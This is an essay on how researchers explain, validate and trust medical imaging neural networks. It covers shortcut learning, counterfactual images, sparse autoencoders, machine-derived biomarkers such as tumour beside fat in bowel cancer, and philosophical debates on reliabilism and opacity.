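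Oh and Jin accept that a constrained network may describe the disease correctly, but they point out that the researchers assumed the structure when they designed the network, so the network did not discover it. The constraint also leaves open how the network carries out each step, which can still differ from how the body does it.

They think a constraint of this kind would stop a network from substituting positioning for disease. That seems optimistic, because a stage meant to estimate lung damage could still estimate it from the position of the shoulders if the two were correlated in the training data.

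### Possible and actual explanations

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, is more hopeful about what networks can teach us. She argues that our understanding is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, rather than by our inability to follow its calculations.

Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which uses only a checkerboard and two kinds of coin. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule never requires most of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind. This is a how-possibly explanation because it describes one way segregation could arise. For a how-actually explanation of segregation in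 real cities, researchers needed evidence about why people move house. Some limited evidence arrived years later, but researchers could not have obtained it by studying the model more closely.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are equally hard to inspect:

- One detects melanoma in photographs of moles. Its link to the disease is strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous.
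- Deep Patient predicts future illnesses from medical records, and its link is weaker. It was surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. This suggests that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
- The third guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but grooming and the conventions of dating photographs could explain it too.

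Sullivan's remedy is evidence from outside the network, such as clinical trials, studies that follow patients for years, and further models. Oh and Jin largely agree. But Sullivan's melanoma example shows that the link between a network and what doctors know can look stronger than it is. Doctors' knowledge is about moles, but if they tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, the network might be using the ruler. Outside evidence about a feature is of little help until we know that the network uses that feature, so a faithful explanation is necessary but not enough to establish a discovery.

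Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. On this view, a network finds a real dependence in the data, but we don't know the causal mechanism behind it. Jensen compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining it. The comparison fits a biomarker whose connection with a disease is well established but not understood. It also fits the COVID-19 networks, which found a real dependence that came from how people had collected the images.

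Oh and Jin accept the more modest claim that explanations of networks supply hypotheses, but only if researchers can connect the description of a network with existing theory, compare it with a system they already understand, or test it on the phenomenon itself. Until then, it describes only an instrument. The search for sex differences in the retina met that condition, because Delavari and colleagues tested their predictions on new photographs without the network. The measurements would have supported the confirmed differences just as well if the predictions had been guesses, although guesses would probably have been worse predictions.

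### How much the argument rules out

Oh and Jin are right that accuracy and a faithful explanation do not reveal how a disease works, but many medical claims do not require knowing that. A biomarker only has to be a property of the body that indicates the disease, so it does not matter if a network predicts the disease perfectly through a different mechanism. It would be a serious objection if the network relied on letters in the corner of an X-ray or the height of a patient's shoulders, and researchers have to rule out such things each time.

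McCormick offers a useful standard for when researchers have ruled out enough rival explanations. A question about a mechanism is answered when every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. Researchers therefore need to eliminate only the rival explanations that would change the answer.

For the diabetes network, one such question is whether its score contains any information about the disease beyond the amount of fat in the trunk. Researchers could measure that fat with CT scans and compare patients who have equal amounts of it. If the score did not help predict which of them had diabetes, it would contain no such information, whether the network responds to the fat itself or to something in the ribs that correlates with it. Neither the network's AUC nor knowing which of these it responds to would help determine whether the fat causes diabetes.

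## Turning a machine's pattern into something people can see and measure

Researchers can use a CT scan to check whether trunk fat explains the diabetes network's predictions, because someone has already proposed fat as the feature. Often no one has proposed a feature, and researchers have only a prediction and perhaps a bright patch on a heat map. They then need to find a property they can describe, measure in new patients and compare with the disease. They have done this by teaching people to look where the network responds, generating altered images that change its prediction, and splitting its internal numbers into simpler components.

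### Sun damage around a skin lesion

An actinic keratosis is a rough patch of skin caused by years of sunlight, and it can turn into cancer. Networks had proved much better than experts at diagnosing the pigmented kind, and Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They trained a network on magnified photographs of seven kinds of pigmented skin lesion and made a Grad-CAM map for every training image. They then used hand-drawn outlines of the lesions to divide the average score of the surrounding skin by the average score of the lesion. This ratio was 0.48 when the network's answer was actinic keratosis and 0.32 when it was anything else. The network still responded mainly to the lesion, but the surrounding skin counted for more in this diagnosis than in the others.

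The pattern had a medical explanation. Chronic sun damage causes these lesions, so the skin around them always shows damage, whereas the skin around a mole may not. Tschandl and colleagues suspected that doctors concentrate on the lesion and miss this clue. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler explain in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* that they got the idea from an article a reviewer had recommended, not from the maps alone.

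They tested it on 189 fourth-year medical students in Vienna. After a half-hour lecture on examining skin lesions, the students diagnosed 25 photographs, six of which showed actinic keratoses. The lecturer then told them to look for sun-damaged skin around such lesions, and they repeated the test. Correct diagnoses of actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct diagnoses overall from 55.2% to 59.1%.

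No comparison group repeated the test without the clue, so practice could explain the improvement, but this is unlikely because nearly all of the increase came from the photographs of actinic keratoses. Six of the 25 photographs showed this condition, so a gain of 14.8 points on those six raises the overall score by about 3.6 points. Practice should also have improved the students' scores on the other 19 photographs, but those scores barely rose. If the students had simply started giving the diagnosis more often, their scores on those 19 would have fallen. However, six photographs is a small number, and nobody tested the students on new ones.

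The clue helped the students, but it may not be what the network uses. Actinic keratoses often occur on the face, so the network might instead respond to the pores and fine hairs of facial skin, or to the camera of a clinic that sees many of these patients. A coarse map of the background would look much the same in each case. To test whether the network uses the clue, researchers could digitally move a lesion from damaged to undamaged skin on the same part of the body and see whether the network's answer changes.

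### Fat beside a tumour

Doctors already knew that sunlight causes actinic keratoses, but a network trained on bowel cancer led its developers to a sign they had not been looking for. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained it to predict which patients would die of the disease from microscope slides of tumours removed in Graz, Austria. For each patient, the network received small random patches from in and around the tumour, and how long the patient had lived. Nobody marked anything on the slides as a good or bad sign.

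The researchers then looked for visible properties that might explain the network's risk scores. A separate network, built to judge how similar two images are, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorted patches with similar numbers into 200 groups. The researchers measured how much of each patient's tumour belonged to each group and tested how well these amounts predicted the risk score. They ran the same test on nine facts that doctors already record, such as the tumour's grade and how far it has spread.

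| | 1,239 patients, 1984–2007 | 738 patients, 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the network for death within five years | 0.698 | 0.686 |
| Variation in its scores explained by recorded facts | 18% | 18% |
| Variation explained by ten groups of patches | 57% | 61% |
| Variation explained by all 200 groups | 73% | 80% |
| AUC of the amount of one group, tumour beside fat | 0.661 | 0.682 |

The group in the last row consists of small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to a lot of fat. The network gave these patches an average risk score of 2.76, far above the next-highest group's 0.97. Patches in which cancer had invaded lymph or blood vessels, a well-known bad sign, averaged 1.03. The amount of tumour beside fat predicted death almost as well as the network did.

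The feature predicted survival even when Wulczyn and colleagues compared only tumours in the same depth category. This comparison matters because there is fat outside the bowel wall, so a tumour that touches it may just have grown deep, and doctors already record depth.

To test whether people could recognise the feature, two pathologists and three people who were not specialists in tissue classified 200 patches. The pathologists' answers matched the clustering program's labels for 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the others' matched for between 90.0% and 95.5%. A hospital would need people to judge how much of a whole tumour has the feature, which is harder than recognising it in a small patch.

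Later research makes the finding more convincing. Pathologists had independently described places where tumour cells touch fat cells directly, with no connective tissue between them. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, linked this sign to the one from the network and reported that pathologists can learn to score it. Wulczyn and Steiner co-authored the paper, so the comparison itself was not independent.

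A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, also reports substantial overlap between the two signs. It found that widespread contact with fat, as measured by the machine-derived feature, carries a higher risk than contact in a few places. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined more than 4,000 patients in four international groups and found tumour directly touching fat more often in patients deep learning had classed as high-risk.

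People can therefore find and measure the feature without the network, but its boundaries are less clear. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) found a related group of patches, with inflamed fat but few tumour cells, that predicted the spread of bowel cancer to the lymph nodes. It warns that a machine-made group can mix several features, so no precise definition fits every patch.

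No one knows why the fat matters, either. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that it may reflect obesity, that fat cells may help the tumour, or that these tumours may spread in ragged strands instead of pushing forward as a solid mass. All the studies in the meta-analysis used existing records, and differences in treatment could also have affected survival.

### Images altered to change the answer

Grouping patches works when the feature fits inside a patch and resembles itself from one patient to the next. Another approach is to ask what would have to be different about an image for the network to change its answer. A counterfactual image is a generated version of an image that shows this, while the rest stays as similar as possible. Salahuddin and colleagues describe several methods, including one for chest X-rays that has four steps:

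1. Train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress and rebuild images. The encoder $E$ turns an X-ray $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, $z = E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ turns the list back into an X-ray.
2. Give the rebuilt X-ray to the diagnostic network $f$, and calculate how a slight change to each number in $z$ would affect the diagnosis.
3. Move the numbers in the direction that makes the diagnosis more likely, by an amount $\lambda$:

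$$z' = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

4. Decode the result, $x' = D(z')$, and compare it with the original.

Repeating the last two steps with different values of $\lambda$ gives a series of images that can be played as a short animation from less to more diseased. The calculation resembles the one used to make adversarial examples, but here every change passes through a decoder trained to produce X-rays, so the change is more likely to look like anatomy than faint noise.

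Counterfactual images can reveal which property of a region matters, while a heat map cannot. If a glaucoma network measures the size of the optic disc, its counterfactual images should show a larger disc. If the network compares the disc with the cup inside it, the images should show a wider cup.

The changes still need to be tested separately. Salahuddin and colleagues describe a study of swelling in diabetic eyes in which researchers repeatedly translated retinal photographs between healthy and diseased versions to exaggerate the differences. They then trained a simple classifier on features from the regions that had changed, and it did about as well as the full network, which shows that those regions contain enough information for the diagnosis. A stricter check is to measure the changed properties in new photographs, as Delavari and colleagues did when they looked for sex differences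 in the retina.

### Changes that come from the generator

Some changes in a counterfactual image may not affect the diagnostic network's output. Patients with heart failure often have both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and an autoencoder trained on their X-rays might represent both with a single number in $z$. If that number is raised, the decoder will produce an image with more fluid and a larger heart. A diagnostic network that responds only to the fluid will then rate the diagnosis as more likely, and experts who compare the two images would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network uses heart size.

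Murtaza (2026) notes in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* that a generator with too few constraints can produce irrelevant differences between the images. A generator can also hide a feature that the diagnosis depends on. If its decoder cannot reproduce the fine grain of bone, no counterfactual image will show a change in that grain.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such unwanted changes occur. Its program edits a chest X-ray according to a written request, such as "right upper lobe mass". This reverses the method above, because the user chooses the change first and then observes how diagnostic networks respond. The program compresses the X-ray, adds random noise, and then removes the noise in steps, using the request to guide the image towards the chosen finding. Cooke and colleagues built it from an existing chest X-ray generator and a general image editor,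 without further training.

A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited images, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 X-rays with no recorded abnormality. They judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to contain them. Emphysema and small lung nodules appeared less reliably, and the researchers dropped them. An unrequested enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most findings, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. The 92% makes some medical sense because fluid in the lungs often comes from heart trouble, but that explanation doesn't apply to findings such as a lung mass, which doesn't enlarge the heart.

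Cooke and colleagues then used six findings to test four diagnostic networks for shortcuts. Each time the program added one finding to an X-ray, they measured how far the X-ray rose in each network's rankings for the other five. All four networks ranked X-rays higher for findings the program had not added. For example, adding a lung mass raised the X-ray by 20 to 58 percentage points in the other rankings from Ark+, the most resistant network. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the networks use one disease as a shortcut to another.

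That is probably right in part, but a network that reports an enlarged heart in an edited X-ray may be correct, because the program often draws one. That explanation works less well for hernias, which a network is also more likely to report after fluid is added. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that even there, the program might leave traces that people cannot see. Asking the program to edit the same X-rays to show a normal chest would help test this, since any change in the networks' answers would then come from the editing itself.

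Retraining provides a further check. Cooke and colleagues trained one network on NIH X-rays together with edited versions of them, and compared it with a network trained on the NIH X-rays alone. On images from Stanford, the AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.06 for all five findings recorded there. On images from Spain, it rose for five of six findings, most for hernia (from 0.78 to 0.90), and fell slightly for lung masses. If the networks' responses had come only from flaws in the edited images, learning to suppress those responses should not have helped with real patients. However, the generator had learned from a large collection in Boston, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information. The new network also tended to miss findings when another was present, because each edited image had only one finding added.

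### Splitting internal numbers into components

A generator shows its changes as pictures, which someone then has to interpret. Researchers can also work directly with the numbers inside a network, but each number usually reflects several things at once. For example, an imaginary network might describe every CT scan with two numbers. Calcified arteries push them in the direction (0.8, 0.6), and an enlarged spleen pushes them in the direction (0.6, −0.8). A patient with badly calcified arteries might then have the numbers (1.6, 1.2), and one with a very large spleen (1.2, −1.6). The first number is high in both patients, so it doesn't distinguish them. Researchers can instead measure along each direction, which gives 2 units of calcification for the first patient and 2 units of spleen enlargement for the second.

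A sparse autoencoder learns such directions without anyone naming them in advance. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied one to Merlin, a foundation model that turns an abdominal CT scan into 2,048 numbers. They also applied one to a language model's numbers for the radiologists' reports, and another to a model of blood tests and other laboratory results. After rescaling the numbers to a common range, giving $\tilde{x}$, the autoencoder calculates a strength for each of 8,192 components, keeps the 40 highest and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from those 40:

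$$z = \text{Top}_{40}(\tilde{x}W_{enc} + b_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = zW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{dec}$ is one direction, like (0.8, 0.6) in the invented example. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the real ones. There are far more directions than numbers, so many combinations of directions could rebuild a scan exactly. The limit of 40 favours directions that each contribute a lot to the rebuilt numbers for some patients and nothing for most others.

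An autoencoder trained only on this goal tends to split broad findings into many narrow ones. Holland and colleagues therefore required the first 128 components to rebuild the numbers as well as they could by themselves, and likewise the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 8,192. The objective is the average error over these four sizes $m$:

$$L = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} \left\lVert \tilde{x} - \left(z_{1:m}W_{dec,\,1:m} + b_{dec}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

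The early components have to describe broad differences between patients, and the later ones add detail.

This produced 4,285 components: 3,315 from the reports, 627 from laboratory results and only 343 from the scans themselves. To find out what each component meant, the researchers took 20 patients in whom it was strong and 20 in whom it was absent, gave their data to a language model, and had the model describe the difference in a sentence. They then checked whether the model could use that sentence to sort 40 other patients correctly.

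### From 4,285 components to a few hundred

Holland and colleagues tested every component against 141 diseases that doctors first recorded one to four years after the scan. To limit chance findings, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of component-disease pairs, 604,185. In 14,652 Stanford patients, 4,463 associations involving 397 components passed this stricter threshold. About half of these associations came from the scans, although the scans supplied only 8% of the components.

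They then applied the same components, unchanged, to other patients:

| Where | Patients | Associations retested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, patients held back | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% |

Few Mayo patients had laboratory results on record, so the researchers retested only the associations from scans and reports there. The community hospital probably had the highest rate because it had the most patients, which makes weak associations easier to confirm. These are good results for components that nobody adjusted to the new hospitals. But the 4,463 associations are not all separate discoveries. One component, which reflects a shortage of blood cells, accounts for 89 of them, and anything common in very ill patients will predict many diseases.

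To separate specific signs from general illness, Holland and colleagues adjusted each association for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol and up to ten other components. They assumed that

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \theta T + r(W)$$

where $Y$ is the disease, $T$ is the strength of the component and $W$ is the set of possible confounders. The function $r$, which a machine learning program estimates, can take any shape, so the confounders may act in complicated ways and in combination. An association survives if $\theta$ is still clearly above zero. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 did, or 26.8%, in the original Stanford patients, and 20.7% of those tested at the Mayo Clinic.

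Some of the losses make medical sense. A component for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations. Cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, causes this fluid to build up and raises the risk of liver cancer, so the fluid can predict the cancer without contributing to it. A component for cirrhosis itself kept six of its nine associations with liver diseases.

The exact share that survives adjustment depends on a cutoff the researchers chose by eye. When testing a component, they did not adjust for any other component that correlated with it at 0.35 or more, because the other might be a near-copy or a consequence of the one being tested. This rule can also exclude a real confounder. Liver disease correlates with an enlarged spleen at 0.46, so the automatic analysis left it out, and an enlarged spleen continued to predict liver cancer at every site. The association weakened when the researchers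 adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings by hand.

One component from the scans predicted sepsis and bacterial pneumonia, but radiologists' reports did not consistently mention anything that matched it. When the researchers looked at the scans, they found badly swollen loops of bowel full of fluid. Anyone can see them once they know to look, and the link is plausible because a blocked bowel can let bacteria through its wall.

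The other, called I87, predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other component. Of these associations, 91 replicated in the other Stanford patients, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic, and 52 remained after adjustment. I87 is strongest in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but it still predicted disease when the researchers analysed patients with and without that operation separately. They could not identify what it is. They suggest it may be an unrecognised sign of disease, but it may also be a mixture of several things, as they found some other components to be.

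Holland and colleagues also compared their components with published knowledge. An AI agent searched 342,647 papers and reconstructed 411 known markers for 21 diseases. Adding ten components per disease to these markers raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774, though the AUC for dementia did not rise. This is evidence that the components add information to well-known markers, but weaker evidence that they are new to medicine, because the search kept only papers from leading journals or with at least 50 citations.

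### Whether people can learn to see it

When a machine's pattern is one that humans can learn to see, people who have never used the network can find it from a description, so other hospitals can measure it and try to prove it wrong. That is how the fat beside bowel tumours came to be studied in thousands of patients. But whether people can learn to see a pattern is not a reliable test of whether it is real or an artefact.

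But a pattern that people can learn to see may still be an artefact. One of the ten groups of patches that best explained the bowel cancer network's scores consisted of out-of-focus regions, mostly showing less aggressive tumour, and was associated with a lower risk. Blur is easy to learn to spot, but it comes from the microscope scanner. The link between this group of patches and the network's score was clear in the patients from 1984 to 2007 but not in the later ones.

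Learning to diagnose a disease from a feature also doesn't show that the feature causes the disease. The students in Vienna would have improved just as much if sun damage only occurred alongside actinic keratoses without helping to cause them. Research on sunlight and skin shows that it does help cause them. The students would also have improved whether or not the network responded to sun damage, because their test used only the photographs and the correct diagnoses.

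People may fail to learn a feature because it was taught poorly. One of the two research groups that taught people to tell sex from retinal photographs had much better results than the other, and the different test formats only partly explain why. Other features may be impossible for people to learn, however they are taught. A pattern spread faintly over thousands of pixels can be a real property of the tissue even if no one can detect it by eye.

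A stronger version of the test would randomly assign students to learn either the proposed clue or an equally believable one that the researchers had made up, such as the direction of the hairs around a lesion. Both groups would then diagnose new photographs. If the groups improved equally, the benefit would have come from looking harder at the background, not from the proposed clue.

An instrument can measure features that people cannot see, as the spectrometer did with the bulbuls' beaks. Holland and colleagues have released their software, so any hospital with suitable scans can already measure I87. But the only instrument that detects I87 is the combination of Merlin and the autoencoder that produced it, so replication at more hospitals could not rule out a quirk of CT scanning that they all share. A second way of measuring I87, from tissue, blood or another kind of scan, would remove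 that doubt, but somebody would first have to work out what I87 might be.

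## Whether doctors may rely on a pattern nobody can see

A hospital could use I87, the unidentified component in abdominal CT scans, to choose patients for closer follow-up without knowing what it is. Doctors would first need to know how often its predictions are right in patients like theirs, and what happens to a patient when they are wrong. Even accurate predictions would not show what I87 reflects. To conclude that it reflects inflammation, for example, doctors would need measurements of inflammation.

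### A record of being right

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that doctors can be justified in trusting the results of a program whose workings nobody can follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, applies the older philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their memories on this basis without knowing how memory works. Durán and Nico Formanek first developed the view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), which calls a process opaque to people who cannot survey every step of its justification.

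Durán and Jongsma use the example of an imaginary program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. If $T$ means that its next results are trustworthy, their definition requires that

$$P(T \mid \text{reliable process}) > P(T \mid \text{earlier success by luck})$$

Suppose two programs have each chosen the right dose ten times. One is right 95% of the time, and the other guesses between two doses. The chance that the next dose is right is 95% for the first and 50% for the second. Doctors therefore need evidence that the process is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

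- tests against known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result is an artefact of the model
- the record of success and failure in building and using such programs
- the judgement of experts

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the approach to machine learning more broadly.

Durán and Jongsma do not think that explanation methods alone can give doctors reason to trust a network. A heat map comes from another algorithm that the doctor also cannot follow, so the doctor needs a reason to trust that one too. The warning is fair, but some explanation methods are much easier to check than the network. Occlusion, for example, only covers part of the image and records the new output. Durán and Jongsma also waver on whether transparency is necessary. They say that reliabilism does not require it, then call it necessary but not sufficient. In *Response to our reviewers*,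 they acknowledge that reliabilism as an alternative to transparency was among their commentators' main worries.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition contrasts reliability with luck, and a shortcut doesn't fit either description. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals succeeded for a reason and would have kept succeeding with new patients from the same hospitals, so tests there would have confirmed its reliability. A claim that a network is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the patients, the machines and the task. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, noting that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

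### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already relies on treatments it can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible theories. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, testing whether a treatment works matters more than explaining it.

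He also warns that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against this charge. They argue, among other things, that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. This is a practical reason to build interpretable systems, because an accurate system doesn't help patients if nobody uses it, but it doesn't show that the clinicians' preference is right.

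Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, examine how far the comparison between networks and drugs holds. In both cases the evidence consists of associations, theory does little to support it, and the workings are obscure. Randomised trials have managed these weaknesses well for drugs, but that does not show that they will for networks. Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison instead suggests research to find tests that would manage the same weaknesses in networks.

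That is a sensible limit, because a network's answer depends on more than the patient's body. Aspirin acts on the body's chemistry, which is much the same everywhere. A network's answer also depends on the scanner, its settings and the software that prepares the image, any of which a hospital may change. Some drugs also stop working, as antibiotics do when bacteria evolve, but a laboratory can grow a patient's bacteria and see within days whether the drug still kills them. A doctor looking at a scan has no comparable test of whether the network still works.

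### Failure without warning

According to Ratti and Zuchowski, researchers usually discover a shortcut only after a network starts making mistakes. They also describe a model that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates, and after a few years those symptoms are less common among infected people. Doctors could foresee the problem if they knew which symptoms the model used, but they may not foresee it if the model is opaque.

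The same change is harder to notice in an image. If new software makes a hospital's X-rays slightly sharper, they may look normal or even better to a radiologist. But a network that has learned to associate sharpness with disease will give more false alarms. If a confounder is present at every hospital, a network that relies on it could pass every test before adoption and fail only when hospitals change how they treat or position patients.

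Using a model can also cause the change. In a well-known case that London discusses, a network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. London points out that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care. But if a hospital had used it to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that lowered their risk, and the prediction might no longer have held.

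Durán and Jongsma also distinguish between trusting a result and being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They begin with the gap between believing a prediction and acting on it.

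Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that proof of a program's accuracy may not be enough when doctor and patient decide together. Holm discusses an example in which a program ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The patient would want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and her doctor could say only that the program is usually right. The argument is convincing for treatment decisions in which a patient must weigh one kind of harm against another. It is weaker for a program that only selects people for a further test, because the patient mainly needs to know how often its alarms are right and what the test involves.

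*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves and justify their decisions. But Holm notes that doctors who see a heat map tend to assume that the network used whatever they would have looked for themselves. The risk of misreading the map this way is greatest when the network uses a sign that doctors don't know.

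### Microscopes, scanners and networks

Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the scanner. But physicists do understand it. They can explain why a false line sometimes appears in an image of the spinal cord, and can predict that a finer scan will move it. Nobody can yet explain and predict the errors of a large network in this way.

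Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, uses two conditions to describe what is missing. Tracking requires that a tool work according to the field's standards, and tracing requires that scientists can say how the tool reached a result. The polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory method for copying DNA, meets both because biologists can check each step against accepted standards and explain the result. A network that detects cancer from a mark unrelated to the disease fails tracking, and if nobody can tell what it is using, it also fails tracing.

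In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists can rightly trust a microscope without knowing much optics. One reason is that physically different techniques agree. Electron microscopes and fluorescence microscopes, for example, show the same arrangement of small dense bodies in blood platelets. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false pattern. The other reason is that biologists can intervene, for example by injecting fluid into a cell and watching the result. People also make tiny metal grids by shrinking a large drawing, so they know what a good microscope should show when they look at the grid.

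Hacking's argument supports the reliabilists on one point, since it doesn't require the user to have a theory of the instrument, but it does require much else. The sign of tumour beside fat in bowel cancer comes closest to meeting his standard, because pathologists had independently described a similar sign and can find it without the network, neither of which is true of I87.

Intervening is also harder with a network. Researchers can alter an image and watch the prediction change, but they are changing only the picture, whereas the biologist changes the cell itself. They can scan a plastic model containing a lump of known size, much like Hacking's grid, but they can't build a model of a sign that nobody has identified. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence when the output is a single number. Two microscopes that show the same arrangement of dozens of dots are very unlikely to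 do so for unrelated reasons, but two networks can easily give the same yes or no for different reasons.

In 2022, the philosopher Eamon Duede argued that deep learning resembles both scientific instruments and human experts, but that the justification for trusting either doesn't simply carry over to it. Radiologists can't always explain their judgements either, because they sometimes rely on cues they can't name. But a radiologist will stop and ask about a scan that is badly blurred or shows the wrong part of the body, while an ordinary diagnostic network will calculate a probability of cancer even from an unrelated photograph.

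### Pancreatic cancer before a tumour is visible

Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer late, when few patients can be cured. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes REDMOD, a system developed to detect the disease in CT scans that look normal. The researchers used scans of 219 people, taken for other reasons between three months and about three years before they were diagnosed. Radiologists had found no sign of cancer in any of these scans. The comparison group was 1,243 people who had not developed the disease up to three years later.

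The researchers trained the system on 969 of these people, 156 of whom later had cancer, and tested it on the other 493, 63 of whom did. Its AUC was 0.82, and it flagged about 46 of the 63 (73.0%), at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who read the test scans identified 38.9%. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the system flagged 68.0% and the radiologists identified 23.0%, though the whole study included only 56 such patients.

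These results do not show that the system is twice as good as radiologists at finding pancreatic cancer. The study excluded cancers that radiologists had already seen, so it compares the two only on cases that radiologists had missed once. That suits the system's purpose but leaves out visible tumours. Sensitivity also favours whoever reports cancer more readily, and a radiologist has good reason not to report it in a pancreas that looks normal.

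False alarms limit how doctors could use the system. In an outside group of 539 people without the cancer, it correctly cleared 81.3%, so it flagged nearly one in five. Combining that figure with a sensitivity of 73% gives the following results for 10,000 people. The last two rows are illustrations:

| Share who develop the cancer | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
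| 12.8%, as in the test | 933 | 1,631 | 36% |
| 1% | 73 | 1,851 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 1,868 | 0.4% |

The researchers can adjust the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more cancers.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the system as externally validated, but the two outside groups contained no cancer patients, so a program that labeled every scan cancer-free would have scored perfectly on them. The outside tests show that the false alarm rate does not rise sharply elsewhere, but they don't show whether the system finds cancer in patients from hospitals outside the study.

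### What the pancreas model measures

REDMOD differs from most of the networks discussed so far because people wrote the formulas for its measurements. One program outlines the pancreas, and others calculate many properties of the area inside. The final prediction depends on 40 of these properties, and 90% of those 40 describe texture after a wavelet filter has separated the image into coarse and fine variation.

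Such a filter can distinguish two textures that have the same number of bright and dark pixels. For example, suppose one row of four pixels has brightness 100, 110, 100, 110, and another has 100, 100, 110, 110. Both rows have the same average and range. But the neighbours within each pair differ by 10 in the first row and 0 in the second, while the averages of the two pairs differ by 0 in the first row and 10 in the second. Measurements made without the filter gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the full set.

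So researchers can say exactly what the system calculates, which partly meets Ratti's tracing condition, but they still don't know what in the tissue changes the texture. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the change to disruptions in the structure of the pancreas that are too subtle to see. In *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, Ajit Goenka of the Mayo Clinic told the American Gastroenterological Association that the cancer produces a detectable signal well before a mass becomes visible. That may be right, but the texture could also reflect a condition that makes cancer more likely, or something that accompanies the cancer without causing it or being caused by it.

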